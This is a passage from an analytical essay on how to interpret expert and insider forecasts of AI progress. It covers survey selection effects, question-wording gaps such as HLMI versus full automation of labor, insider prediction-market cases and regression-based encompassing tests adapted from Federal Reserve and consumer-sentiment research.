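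Researchers who answer a survey question seem to give later dates than researchers who volunteer a prediction. The organizers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked attendees when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that, of 123 people, 3 chose 11 to 25 years, 50 chose more than 50 years and 50 chose never. The demanding wording must have pushed some answers later. Still, about 2 percent picked a range close to the one that contains a third of the published predictions.

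AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people, and judged that surveys give dates roughly a decade later. One survey's date was 23 years later than the matching statements, another's was 2 years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. A decade is still a useful rough estimate of the effect of people choosing whether to speak. Someone with a startling date has more reason to write an article, and an editor has more reason to print it.

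### People who work on human-level AI

If optimism draws people into a field, it should draw them even more strongly into the part of the field that aims at human-level machines. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares predictions, made since 2000, of the date by which human-level AI would be more likely than not. The median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everybody else. The samples are tiny, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and 6 people in each of the remaining groups, and the predictions were made over a period of at least twelve years.

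AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups' forecasts to put an upper limit on the selection effect. If selection explained the entire difference, the bias would be about two decades for AGI researchers relative to other AI researchers, and several decades for AI researchers relative to outsiders. If knowledge explains part of the difference, the bias is smaller. Outsiders are also a selected group, since people who expected little progress in AI stayed out of the field, so a little of each gap should be attributed to their pessimism.

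The gap was smaller in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which found medians of 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the top authors. This comparison involves a second round of selection, because only 29 percent of the top authors replied, compared with 65 percent of the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom had hosted the AGI group's conference, and they expected that most of the top authors had never heard of them.

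It remains unclear why the AGI researchers gave earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers three possible explanations: selection, the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take), and that AGI researchers were closer to the work and saw something others would learn later. Later forecasts give the third explanation some support, because the wider field has moved towards the AGI group. By the end of 2024, the median date for AI researchers in general was 2042, exactly halfway between the dates the two groups had given earlier. However, the definitions differ and neither date has arrived, so the AGI group's date may still prove too early.

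Generalist forecasters don't provide a neutral baseline either. 80,000 Hours notes that people who forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, seem unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI only a 25 percent chance by 2048, but they lacked expertise in AI, and some of their forecasts about the computing power used in training have already proved wrong.

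### Reasons to understate progress

The incentives described so far mostly favour early dates, and critics of the laboratories tend to discuss only these. Laboratories also have reasons to make progress look slower than it is. A company that tells a legislature its models will soon do most office work invites new laws and alerts competitors that a method works.

Safety thresholds create a more specific motive. Several laboratories have published policies that require stronger safeguards or a delay when a model reaches a stated level of capability, such as being able to help substantially with making a biological weapon. Suppose an internal test result falls close to such a threshold. The team interpreting it knows that one reading means launching next month and the other means months of extra security work. The team can reach the convenient reading without falsifying anything, by asking for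 another round of tests or deciding that the test measured the danger poorly.

The same motive can affect what a company measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that laboratories may hesitate to develop or share figures on how far AI has automated their research, because of competition and worries about regulators and reputation. METR judged that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. This shows that an official document can err in this direction, but not why, since commercial secrecy and fear of regulation could each lead a company to understate it.

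How much a forecaster should adjust a laboratory's dates, and in which direction, depends on the laboratory's audience, so adding five years to every date won't work. A company's fundraising pitch probably leans towards fast progress, while its report on whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold probably leans towards slow progress, and employees who answer anonymous surveys have heard both.

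### What people do at their own expense

Laboratory staff lose little by saying something that turns out to be wrong, so some observers prefer to watch what they do when a mistake would hurt them. The idea is sound, but most such actions have several possible motives, and the beliefs behind them are often about something other than the speed of AI progress.

When employees who predict a transformed economy sell their shares, ordinary caution usually explains the sale as well as disbelief does, even though share sales look like the most direct evidence of disbelief. An employee might have $100,000 in savings and shares that are equally likely to become worth $4 million or nothing, an expected value of $2 million. If each doubling of wealth matters equally to this employee, a common assumption in economics, then keeping the shares is as good as having √($4.1 million × $0.1 million), or about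 $640,000, for certain. Subtracting the savings leaves $540,000, so the employee should accept any offer for the shares above that, even while believing that they are worth nearly four times as much on average.

Holding shares is no clearer a sign of what employees expect, because private companies often restrict when staff may sell. A share price also does not measure the speed of AI progress, since an employee who expects very fast progress at a rival company should sell.

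A resignation that forfeits unvested shares (shares the employee would have received by staying longer) is harder to dismiss, because the employee chose to leave despite losing them. But the employee might have left because they think AI is advancing dangerously fast, or because they think progress has stalled and the shares will be worth little. Exhaustion, a quarrel or a better offer could also be the reason. If the employee publicly warns of danger when leaving, the stalled-progress explanation becomes less likely, and giving up the shares makes the warning more credible. Even then, the resignation is better evidence of how bad the person thinks the outcome could be than of when they expect it.

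The risk of signing a public letter that calls for slower development depends heavily on who else signs. The first employee to sign at a company may endanger their career, whereas the five-hundredth is safe, and when management supports the letter, it may be riskier not to sign. A signature also shows only that the signer thinks the danger is likely enough to act on. Someone who puts the probability of human extinction at 2 percent might sign, and a survey researcher who counted every signature as a forecast of fast progress would misread that person's view.

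Bets are the clearest of these actions. A contract that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an event happens makes money on average only if the event has more than a 30 percent chance. A bet also has a definite question and a resolution date.

In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he made more than $1.2 million on the betting site Polymarket by using confidential company information. Fortune (2026) reports that he allegedly first bet on Kendrick Lamar to top Google's search trends for people in 2025, then placed new bets after internal data showed another musician, D4vd, in the lead. These are allegations, and they concern search figures rather than AI. If they are true, he changed his bets in response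 to private information, and mood or loyalty to an employer would not explain the change.

OpenAI dismissed an employee who, according to its executive Fidji Simo, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report by Wired, adds that OpenAI has not revealed the person's name or the trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* mentions 77 suspected positions in 60 accounts, including some on the release dates of the video model Sora and of GPT-5. Most of these positions are only grounds for suspicion, since a lucky outsider or a friend of an employee would leave a similar trail.

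These cases count somewhat against the sentiment view, because they suggest that some staff knew facts they could profit from by betting. But the facts concerned search rankings and launch dates, and neither case involves a bet on when HLMI will arrive. Staff who had a real advantage in predicting that might not bet on it anyway, because a long contract ties up money for years. The bettors are also not a typical sample of staff, since they were willing to risk their jobs. Most employees obey the rules and leave no record of what they would have bet.

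Companies place much larger bets when they buy chips and build data centres. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this investment as a useful signal because informed people are risking their own money. The investment does show that executives take rapid growth seriously, but much of the money belongs to shareholders and lenders. An executive who doubts the forecasts may also build anyway, for fear of losing the market to a rival that builds and turns out to be right.

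### What a motive can't prove

Respondents with a motive to mislead can still give correct answers. To show that a survey answer is worthless, a critic has to show that the respondent would have given it whatever the evidence was, and a list of reasons for bias doesn't do that. Even a biased answer can be useful if the bias is steady. If laboratory staff always name dates six years too early, a sudden change in those dates is still informative.

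Selection may also reflect good judgement. Some people joined AI companies because they were optimistic by temperament, and others because they had studied the published results and correctly concluded that progress would be fast. In a survey, both groups appear as people who were optimistic before they joined, but only the first group makes the results less reliable.

Anonymity partly addresses the sentiment view, because unnamed respondents gain little from impressing investors or pleasing a manager. An early date from an anonymous employee therefore deserves more attention than the same date from a chief executive speaking in public. But anonymity does not remove selection, since respondents are still people who chose the field, took the job and opened the survey email.

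A survey researcher could in principle undo that selection by weighting. Among the 1,000 graduates in the example, a fast-progress graduate had a 6 percent chance of ending up in the survey (30 percent of 20 percent), and a slow-progress graduate had a 1 percent chance. Counting each of the 30 fast answers as about 17 people and each of the 5 slow answers as 100 brings both groups to 500 and restores the even split. But the researcher would need to know how likely people of each outlook were to join and to reply, which AI Impacts' demographic checks on nonrespondents can't show.

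## The view that answers depend on how the question is put

Weighting can correct a sample only if respondents already have a date in mind, and people who hold the wording view think many don't. A researcher who spends the week improving a vision system might open a survey, read a question about when machines will do every human task, and come up with a number in under a minute. On this view, the number is weak evidence of what the researcher knows or of any lasting optimism or gloom, because a slightly different question would have produced a different number.

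Opinion polls on other subjects have the same problem. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, recalls a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. People with firm opinions would have answered both versions the same way, so the difference came from people without firm opinions, who reacted to the word used. Alexander thinks most AI researchers also lack firm opinions when asked about human-level AI, since few had considered the matter in those terms before.

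### Tasks and occupations

The largest known wording effect is the gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation. Both questions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and concern what will be feasible rather than what people will adopt. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after it.

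| Round | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues, who give the dates for the first three rounds, say they don't know what causes the gap. Portfolio reports the same uncertainty about the 2024 round. The survey paper points out two differences between the questionnaires besides the definitions.

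One possible explanation for the later FAOL dates is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expect a war or an economic collapse would therefore give later dates for FAOL. But to account for the whole gap, they would have to put the chance of such a disruption at 80 percent or more. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. The median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 50 percent chance within 40 years, and the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it a 10 percent chance within 50 years. If the two milestones are the same event, and only the chance of disruption separates the answers, the chance of avoiding disruption can be at most 10 percent divided by 50 percent, or 20 percent.

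The two groups also answer different questions beforehand. The FAOL group first estimates when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Each person then names an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and estimates when that will happen. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach the FAOL question, while the HLMI group does not do this exercise. This could explain much of the gap, and if it does, the later FAOL date may be the more carefully considered one. AI Impacts could test this by giving half of the HLMI group the same preliminary questions.

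Respondents may also think that a job is more than a list of tasks, because a head nurse, for example, decides which patient to see first and notices when a colleague is struggling. But these are tasks too, and the HLMI definition covers every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the gap look less strange than it is by describing HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions" about as well as a typical person. Machines could meet that standard long before they could do all jobs, and AI Impacts asked about a much more demanding one.

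Most readers hear the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Grace herself had warned in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the headline estimate "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

Adamczewski pools the two sets of answers with equal weight. Together with some other changes to the method, this gives a 50% chance by 2073. He argues that people will quote a single number whatever the researchers do, so that number should reflect both questions. But 2073 lies between two groups of answers that are decades apart, and a different mix of questions would have given a different year. In a footnote, he acknowledges that a purist might instead call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable".

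### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts asks date questions in two formats that use the same definition of the milestone, whereas it is debatable whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event. Respondents fill in years in the fixed-probabilities format and probabilities in the fixed-years format. Someone with a settled forecast would describe the same curve in both.

In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 17 years, and the fixed-years group gave it even odds within 34 years. The well-known date of 2047 combines the first group's 2040 with the second group's 2057. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

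Adamczewski's analysis gives the medians of what people actually typed, before anyone fitted a curve.

| Format | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance within 10 and 20 years | 10 and 30 percent | 0 and 2 percent |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50 percent (40 years) | 10 percent (50 years) |

The way a question is put also affects forecasts about a single job. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50 percent. When it asked other respondents for the year in which that chance would reach 50 percent, about 85 percent named 2043 or earlier.

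Neither paper establishes why the two formats produce different results, but what respondents are asked to fill in probably influences their answers. Someone asked for the year by which a milestone has a 90 percent chance of happening must treat it as almost certain to happen, while someone asked for the chance "within 10 years" can enter a small number. People who think HLMI may never arrive also have no sensible way to answer in the fixed-probabilities format. Some respondents entered enormous numbers, which made the mean wait for a 90 percent chance of HLMI about 457,000 years. This is one reason AI Impacts averages probabilities rather than years.

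Grace and her co-authors also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own areas had covered since they began working in them, then calculated how long the rest would take at the same rate. An area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, would need another twenty. The median was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives some support to the earlier date, but HLMI also depends on the slowest areas, and the median doesn't show how long those would take.

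### What the 2022 panel said about the past

In 2022 AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions about particular milestones with almost the same wording. Alexander judged, with some help, which of 32 milestones AI had reached, then compared the two sets of answers. The 2016 panel did well. Six milestones had come later than its median date and six earlier, and only one outcome fell outside its 90 percent range: AI failed to master the video game Angry Birds on time. The panel had also predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

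The 2022 panel did badly on questions whose answers it could have looked up. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, and the judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The panel expected the milestone to be met in 2027. AI had also learned to write simple sorting programs in 2021, but the panel expected this in 2025.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about the past, and added a few years to be safe. Alexander therefore looked at five milestones that, in the judges' view, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The panel had predicted that they were four, five, five, nine and ten years away. The error is slightly worse than Alexander suggests, because the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could manage it in under a year if it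 chose to, and by that standard these tasks were probably feasible when the panel answered.

Alexander attributes both results to a habit of speech. People express that a task is easy, fairly hard or very hard by saying it is about three, five to ten, or fifty years away, whatever the current year is. Suppose researchers always say "seven years" for a fairly hard task. In 2016 they would name 2023, and in 2022 they would name 2029. If a machine does the task in 2023, the first panel is right and the second, asked only a year before the event, is six years off, though both could have answered without knowing anything about the task.

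He tests this by measuring how far the predicted dates moved between the surveys, which were six years apart. If respondents had a fixed date in mind, their predictions would stay the same, and if they had a fixed number of years in mind, their predictions would move six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. Grace and colleagues also found that the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later. Some of the 2016 panel's accuracy was therefore probably luck, because the number of years that sounded reasonable in 2016 happened to match how fast AI then advanced.

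Alexander's score for the second panel, with nine milestones early and none late, exaggerates the contrast. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest date the 2022 panel had given was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. This objection doesn't apply to the poker and ChatGPT examples, since the panel was wrong about them however the other milestones turn out.

The comparison also contains evidence that some respondents were thinking. Three dates moved earlier by 14 years or more: writing a best-selling novel, winning the Putnam mathematics competition, and proving theorems fit for a top journal. The last moved from 2066 to 2037, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the panel was right to move it earlier. A fixed habit of speech would have pushed all three dates later. A robotics researcher who hasn't heard about a poker program is uninformed, which is a different failing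 from being easily swayed by words. Either failing counts against the information view, since these respondents had missed even public facts.

### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

Carefully written questions can have the same problem. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute showed its LEAP panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would, at that time, choose each as the best match. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, plan and book a family holiday, and make a song that listeners rate as highly as a record label's. Robots make coffee and unload dishwashers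 in some homes. The AI must also do such work reliably and cost no more than a human professional.

No scenario described AI stalling or advancing only a little. Bouchard was concerned about anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to a value given in the question. A panellist who sees so much progress labelled "slow" may conclude that well-informed people expect at least that much.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity. He argued that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario and above the rapid one, and that the panel could understand this. A survey with a scenario for every possibility would tire people and make their answers worse. LEAP has other questions for the extremes, and most of its questions are ordinary forecasts that can be checked against what happens. He also said that some people had made the opposite complaint,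 that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

Bouchard answered that sophistication doesn't protect people from anchoring, and that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from one version of it. The second point is stronger. On average, the panel expected 23 percent of its members to choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent to choose slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. Roughly this split would appear if the scenarios bracketed the panel's real expectations, but also if people with no firm view picked the middle option, whatever it contained. A second version of the question, with a stagnation scenario at the bottom and the current "slow" scenario in the middle, would distinguish the two explanations.

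Bouchard cited the gap between HLMI and FAOL as proof that wording can matter this much. Murphy accepted that wording always has some influence, but thought people could reasonably deny that automating all tasks means automating all occupations. He said LEAP was running its own tests of wording and would publish them.

The Institute no longer reports these vote shares as probabilities, but they still don't record how confident panellists are in their predictions. A panellist who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" writes 30, and so does one who is 99 percent sure. Murphy had defended the format because asking panellists to predict their colleagues' votes lets the Institute reward accuracy on a question that is otherwise hard to settle.

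### Why more respondents don't help

A large sample reduces the random error in a survey's median, but not a shift that the wording causes in every answer. Defenders of surveys sometimes overlook this second error when they argue that the median of a thousand answers is reliable even if individual answers are careless. Suppose that each answer is the sum of three parts: the view the person would reach after careful thought, the shift caused by the wording, and random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 years, it gives the median of the 774 people who answered the FAOL question in 2023 an error of about 1.25 × 40 ÷ √774, or 1.8 years. With ten times as many people, that error would fall to about 0.6 years, but a shared shift of 30 years would still move the median by 30 years.

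The confidence bands on AI Impacts' charts measure only sampling error, which is small because the sample is large. Adamczewski worries that a casual reader might mistake these narrow bands for the range of expert opinion. A band that held 95 percent of the individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole chart.

Random assignment also rules out private information and sentiment, the explanations in the two previous sections, as causes of these gaps. The people who answered in years and those who answered in probabilities came from the same mailing in the same month and had the same mix of moods, employers and private information, so these factors cannot explain the 17-year gap between their answers.

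Answers also depend on who is answering. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had done so in North America. If wording alone determined the answers, the two groups would have given much the same dates, apart from noise. The difference came from something respondents brought with them, whether knowledge or temperament.

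Answers to some questions also change little when AI Impacts rewords them. In 2023 it asked three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. One version added a limit of 100 years, and another specified that humans had lost control of AI. AI Impacts reports medians of 5 or 10 percent for all three.

All three versions asked for a percentage, however, and the choice of scale can affect answers more than the wording does. In a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, one group asked about human extinction by 2100 gave a median of 5 percent. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Its median was 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of 750,000. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen this effect only once,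 and that nobody has shown that the tiny numbers are better. It adds that if reflection led people towards the tiny numbers, respondents who had thought a great deal about advanced AI should have given much lower probabilities than the rest, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. Murphy regards the effect as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, separate from the phrasing of questions in general.

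### Narrow questions and repeated questions

Respondents have to invent less when a question concerns the near future and a published measurement. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI model can complete 80 percent of the time. The institute told forecasters that the figure was 1.5 hours and asked how high it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

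It also asked when the figure would reach 8 hours, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These dates fit poorly with the answers to the first question. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the figure would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The public's forecast of 3 hours implies the end of 2027, ten years before the date the public gave. Progress would have to slow almost to a halt to justify 2037. Some forecasters may have expected a sharp slowdown, but more likely people based their first answer on the stated baseline and their second on a general feeling about AI.

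The answers agreed partly because the baseline gave everyone the same starting point, and roughly doubling it is an easy guess. A shared starting point can also lead a group to agree on the wrong number. Precise wording doesn't give experts knowledge they lack, either. In response to a clear question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

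When a question can't be made narrow, the best protection against wording effects is to repeat it. If the wording shifts answers by the same amount in every round, subtracting one round from the next removes the shift. AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly identical for this reason. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. By the 2024 round, they had moved another 5 and 18 years earlier. Even the 2023 question format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The answers to both questions, in both formats, therefore indicate that researchers came to expect faster progress, though the size of the change depends on the question.

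The method is less reassuring for earlier years. From 2016 to 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later, so a reader who saw only one would have misjudged the trend. The pool of respondents also changed in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six, although it found that people from the new venues held similar opinions. Following the same people would make the comparison cleaner, but few remain available. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) went back to the 2016 respondents after three years and could match the answers of 49.

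The same words can also mean different things to respondents in different years. A respondent in 2016 who read about machines doing "every task" may have pictured a robot, while one in late 2023 may have pictured a better ChatGPT. If picturing a better ChatGPT makes the milestone seem closer, the forecast date will move earlier even though AI Impacts has kept the same wording.

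## How to tell information from sentiment

AI Impacts can measure the effect of a question's wording by giving different versions to randomly chosen respondents. Nobody can test the effect of private information or mood this way, because researchers can't randomly assign respondents to jobs at companies like OpenAI. Instead, they can work out what pattern information and sentiment would each produce in the answers, and then compare the answers with later events. Economists devised most of these tests to find out whether central banks know more than private forecasters, and whether consumers' worries reflect information about the economy or only their mood.

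### A forecast in five parts

A respondent's answer, *F*, is the sum of five parts:

*F* = *P* + *s* + *m* + *b* + *e*

A respondent's forecast can be written as *P* + *s* + *m* + *b* + *e*. *P* is the public forecast, the best anybody could make from published evidence. The other terms are the adjustment justified by the respondent's private information (*s*), the effect of mood (*m*), incentive bias (*b*), and noise, such as a careless guess (*e*). Suppose published evidence gives a model a 40 percent chance of passing some test this year, and an engineer says 70 percent. The extra 30 points might consist of 15 for an unpublished result, 10 for a good month at work and 8 for the engineer's shares in the company, minus 3 for rounding down. A listener knows only the 40 and the 70, and cannot tell how much of the difference comes from private information.

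Selection doesn't need its own term because it determines whose moods and information enter the sample. A wording effect that shifts every answer equally behaves like a constant bias. *Macroeconomic Persistence and Forward Information* (Goldstein and Gorodnichenko, 2019) similarly splits economic forecasts into a standard prediction and an adjustment for information about the future. Surveys of AI experts need the extra terms because the adjustment may have nothing to do with information.

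The outcome, *Y*, usually differs from the public forecast too. That surprise, *Y* − *P*, is the sum of *s* and whatever the insider could not foresee. The insider's gap, *F* − *P*, is the sum of *s*, *m*, *b* and *e*. If mood and incentives don't affect the outcome, the surprise and the gap have only *s* in common. If surprises tend to be larger on the questions where the gap is larger, the insider probably had private information.

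A regression measures this by fitting a straight line to the surprises and gaps on many questions. When mood, bias and noise are unrelated to the surprises, the slope of the line is

Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*m* + *b* + *e*))

where Var is the variance, the square of the typical variation from question to question. If private information typically moves an insider's answers by 6 points and everything else moves them by 8, the slope is 36 / (36 + 64), or 0.36. A listener who hears this insider go 10 points higher on one question than on another, relative to the public forecast, should go 3.6 points higher. A slope of 1 would justify going the full 10, and a slope of 0 would justify ignoring the difference.

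### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

This regression is an encompassing test, which checks whether one forecast adds predictive power after accounting for another. Its best-known use is in Romer and Romer (2000), *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, forecast inflation and economic growth before each policy meeting. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years, so commercial forecasters cannot copy them.

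The working-paper version, Romer and Romer (1996), *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared Fed forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with those from three commercial sources, two of which combined the views of many forecasters. Romer and Romer regressed each commercial error (actual inflation minus the commercial forecast) on the Fed's forecast minus the commercial one. Beyond the current quarter, the slopes were typically between 1 and 1.5. If the Fed expected 5 percent inflation and a commercial forecaster expected 4, inflation came out at about 5 percent or a little more on average, so anyone who had seen both forecasts should have ignored the commercial one.

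Romer and Romer checked whether the Fed's advantage over commercial forecasters held up in three ways. They left out the years around the sharp fall in inflation of the early 1980s, which Fed staff had predicted and commercial forecasters had not. They compared each commercial forecast with a Fed forecast from the month before, and they tested the Fed against two or three commercial sources at once. The slope stayed well above zero each time, except for the current quarter when several commercial sources were combined. Running the test on AI forecasts will require similar care with timing. If the public forecast is two months older than the insiders' answers, part of the gap will come from public news released in between.

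Romer and Romer concluded that the Fed's staff were probably "simply better at processing and interpreting information", since the Fed spends far more on forecasting than any commercial firm. They did not think that secret facts explained the Fed's success, despite the reference to private information in their title. The Fed receives official statistics at most a few days early, which can hardly help it forecast inflation a year ahead. Knowing its own plans for interest rates is also a poor explanation, because rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, and the staff's forecasts were already better at one or two quarters.

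An encompassing test on AI forecasts would face the same ambiguity. A slope near 1 would show that laboratory staff had something the public forecast lacked, but this might be skill in reading published papers rather than private information. To rule out skill, researchers would have to compare the staff with equally skilled people outside the laboratories.

The Fed's advantage in forecasting inflation a year ahead also faded. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) reran the test with ten more years of data, this time predicting inflation from the Fed's forecast and a survey of private forecasters together. For inflation four quarters ahead, the Fed's forecast had a weight of 1.57 up to 1991 and 0.28 from 1992 to 2001, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. For the current quarter, the weight hardly changed, going from 0.63 to 0.71.

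The Fed still had more staff after the change, which casts doubt on the theory that its larger staff explained its earlier advantage in forecasting. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that staff may once have had inside knowledge of future policy, or of how much inflation the Fed would tolerate, and that this knowledge became less valuable as the Fed explained itself more openly in the 1990s. Low, stable inflation had also left forecasters with less to predict. In the later period, the private survey's inflation forecasts beyond the current quarter were less accurate than an average of the previous four quarters.

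Insiders at an AI company might lose their advantage in the same way if the company published more of its internal results. The private survey's poor record also shows why a tester should choose the public forecast carefully. Beating the average outsider is weak evidence of private information if a trend extrapolation, which continues a published series at its past rate, would have done so too.

### What consumer sentiment adds

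Consumer surveys resemble AI surveys more than the Fed's forecasts do, because in both, most respondents are not forecasters and aren't rewarded for accuracy. The University of Michigan asks American households about their finances and the economy, and turns the answers into an index of consumer sentiment. In a 1993 Boston Fed article, the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer set out several theories about the index. Consumers' moods might cause recessions by themselves. The answers might contain local knowledge, such as a neighbour's lost job, that official statistics don't yet show. Or they might only repeat the economic news.

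Fuhrer found that income, unemployment, inflation and interest rates could account for about 70 percent of the variation in the index between 1960 and 1990. Most of what looked like a national mood therefore reflected public facts. The remaining 30 percent could be local knowledge, mood or noise, and only comparing it with later spending could help separate them.

Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox (1994), in *Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?*, tested a consumer sentiment index both alone and alongside other economic data. Past values of the index alone explained about 14 percent of the variation in the growth of household spending, but only another 3 percent when added to a model that already contained the other data, according to estimates reported in *Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Regional Consumption?* (Garrett, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang, 2003). Most of what the index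 seemed to predict could be predicted without it. An AI survey could likewise seem to predict progress well but add very little to a chart of past test scores.

The size of the remaining effect depends on which survey the model uses and what else it includes. Garrett and colleagues describe a later analysis in which the Michigan index lost its predictive power after interest rates and share prices were added, while an index from the Conference Board, a business research group, kept some. French, Kelley and Qi (2013) found that the Michigan indexes added modest predictive power, but households' expectations of their own income growth added more. That fits the information view, because people have private knowledge of their own jobs but little of the national economy. Similarly, laboratory staff may be more informative about their own team's work than about AI as a whole.

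A relationship that has held for decades can also break. According to the Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026), the correlation between the Michigan index and annual spending growth averaged 0.69 before 2020 and has since fallen close to zero, partly because the survey changed. In April 2024, Michigan began replacing its telephone calls with a web questionnaire, and the average respondent became noticeably less optimistic. The Chicago Fed puts the immediate distortion at about 10 index points and the present one at 25 to 30, and doubts that the new method alone explains the increase. Part of the fall in the index therefore reflects the questionnaire rather than a change in mood.

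### Four questions

An invented example shows what an encompassing test can detect. Insiders forecast higher values than the public on each of four questions about AI. The table gives two possible sets of outcomes, A and B, all in points above the public forecast.

| Question | Insiders' forecast | Outcome in A | Outcome in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
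| 4 | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Average | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The slope calculation starts by subtracting the average of 12.5 from every number. The insiders' gaps become −2.5, 7.5, −7.5 and 2.5, and their squares add up to 125. In A, the outcomes become −3.5, 8.5, −8.5 and 3.5. Multiplying each adjusted outcome by the insiders' adjusted gap for the same question and adding the results gives 145, so the slope is 145 / 125, or 1.16. In B, the same calculation gives −5 / 125, or −0.04.

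The insiders were right on average in both cases, so the averages alone would earn them the same rating. But they knew where the big surprises would come only in A. In B, the outcome on question 2, where they were most confident, exceeded the public forecast by no more than the other outcomes did.

Even a comparison of errors can mislead. The public forecast misses by 12.5 points on average in both cases, while the insiders miss by 1 point in A and 5 in B, so they beat the public forecast both times. But an outsider who added 12.5 points to every public forecast would miss by 6 points in A and only half a point in B. In B, the insiders would have done better to keep their general optimism and drop their opinions about particular questions.

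That is why B suggests general optimism in a fast period. Progress beat the public forecast on every question, so people disposed to expect fast progress were right on all of them, but they showed no sign of knowing on which questions the gap would be larger. The regression shows this only if it includes a constant term. Without one, the line has to pass through zero, the slope in B is 0.83, and the insiders look well informed.

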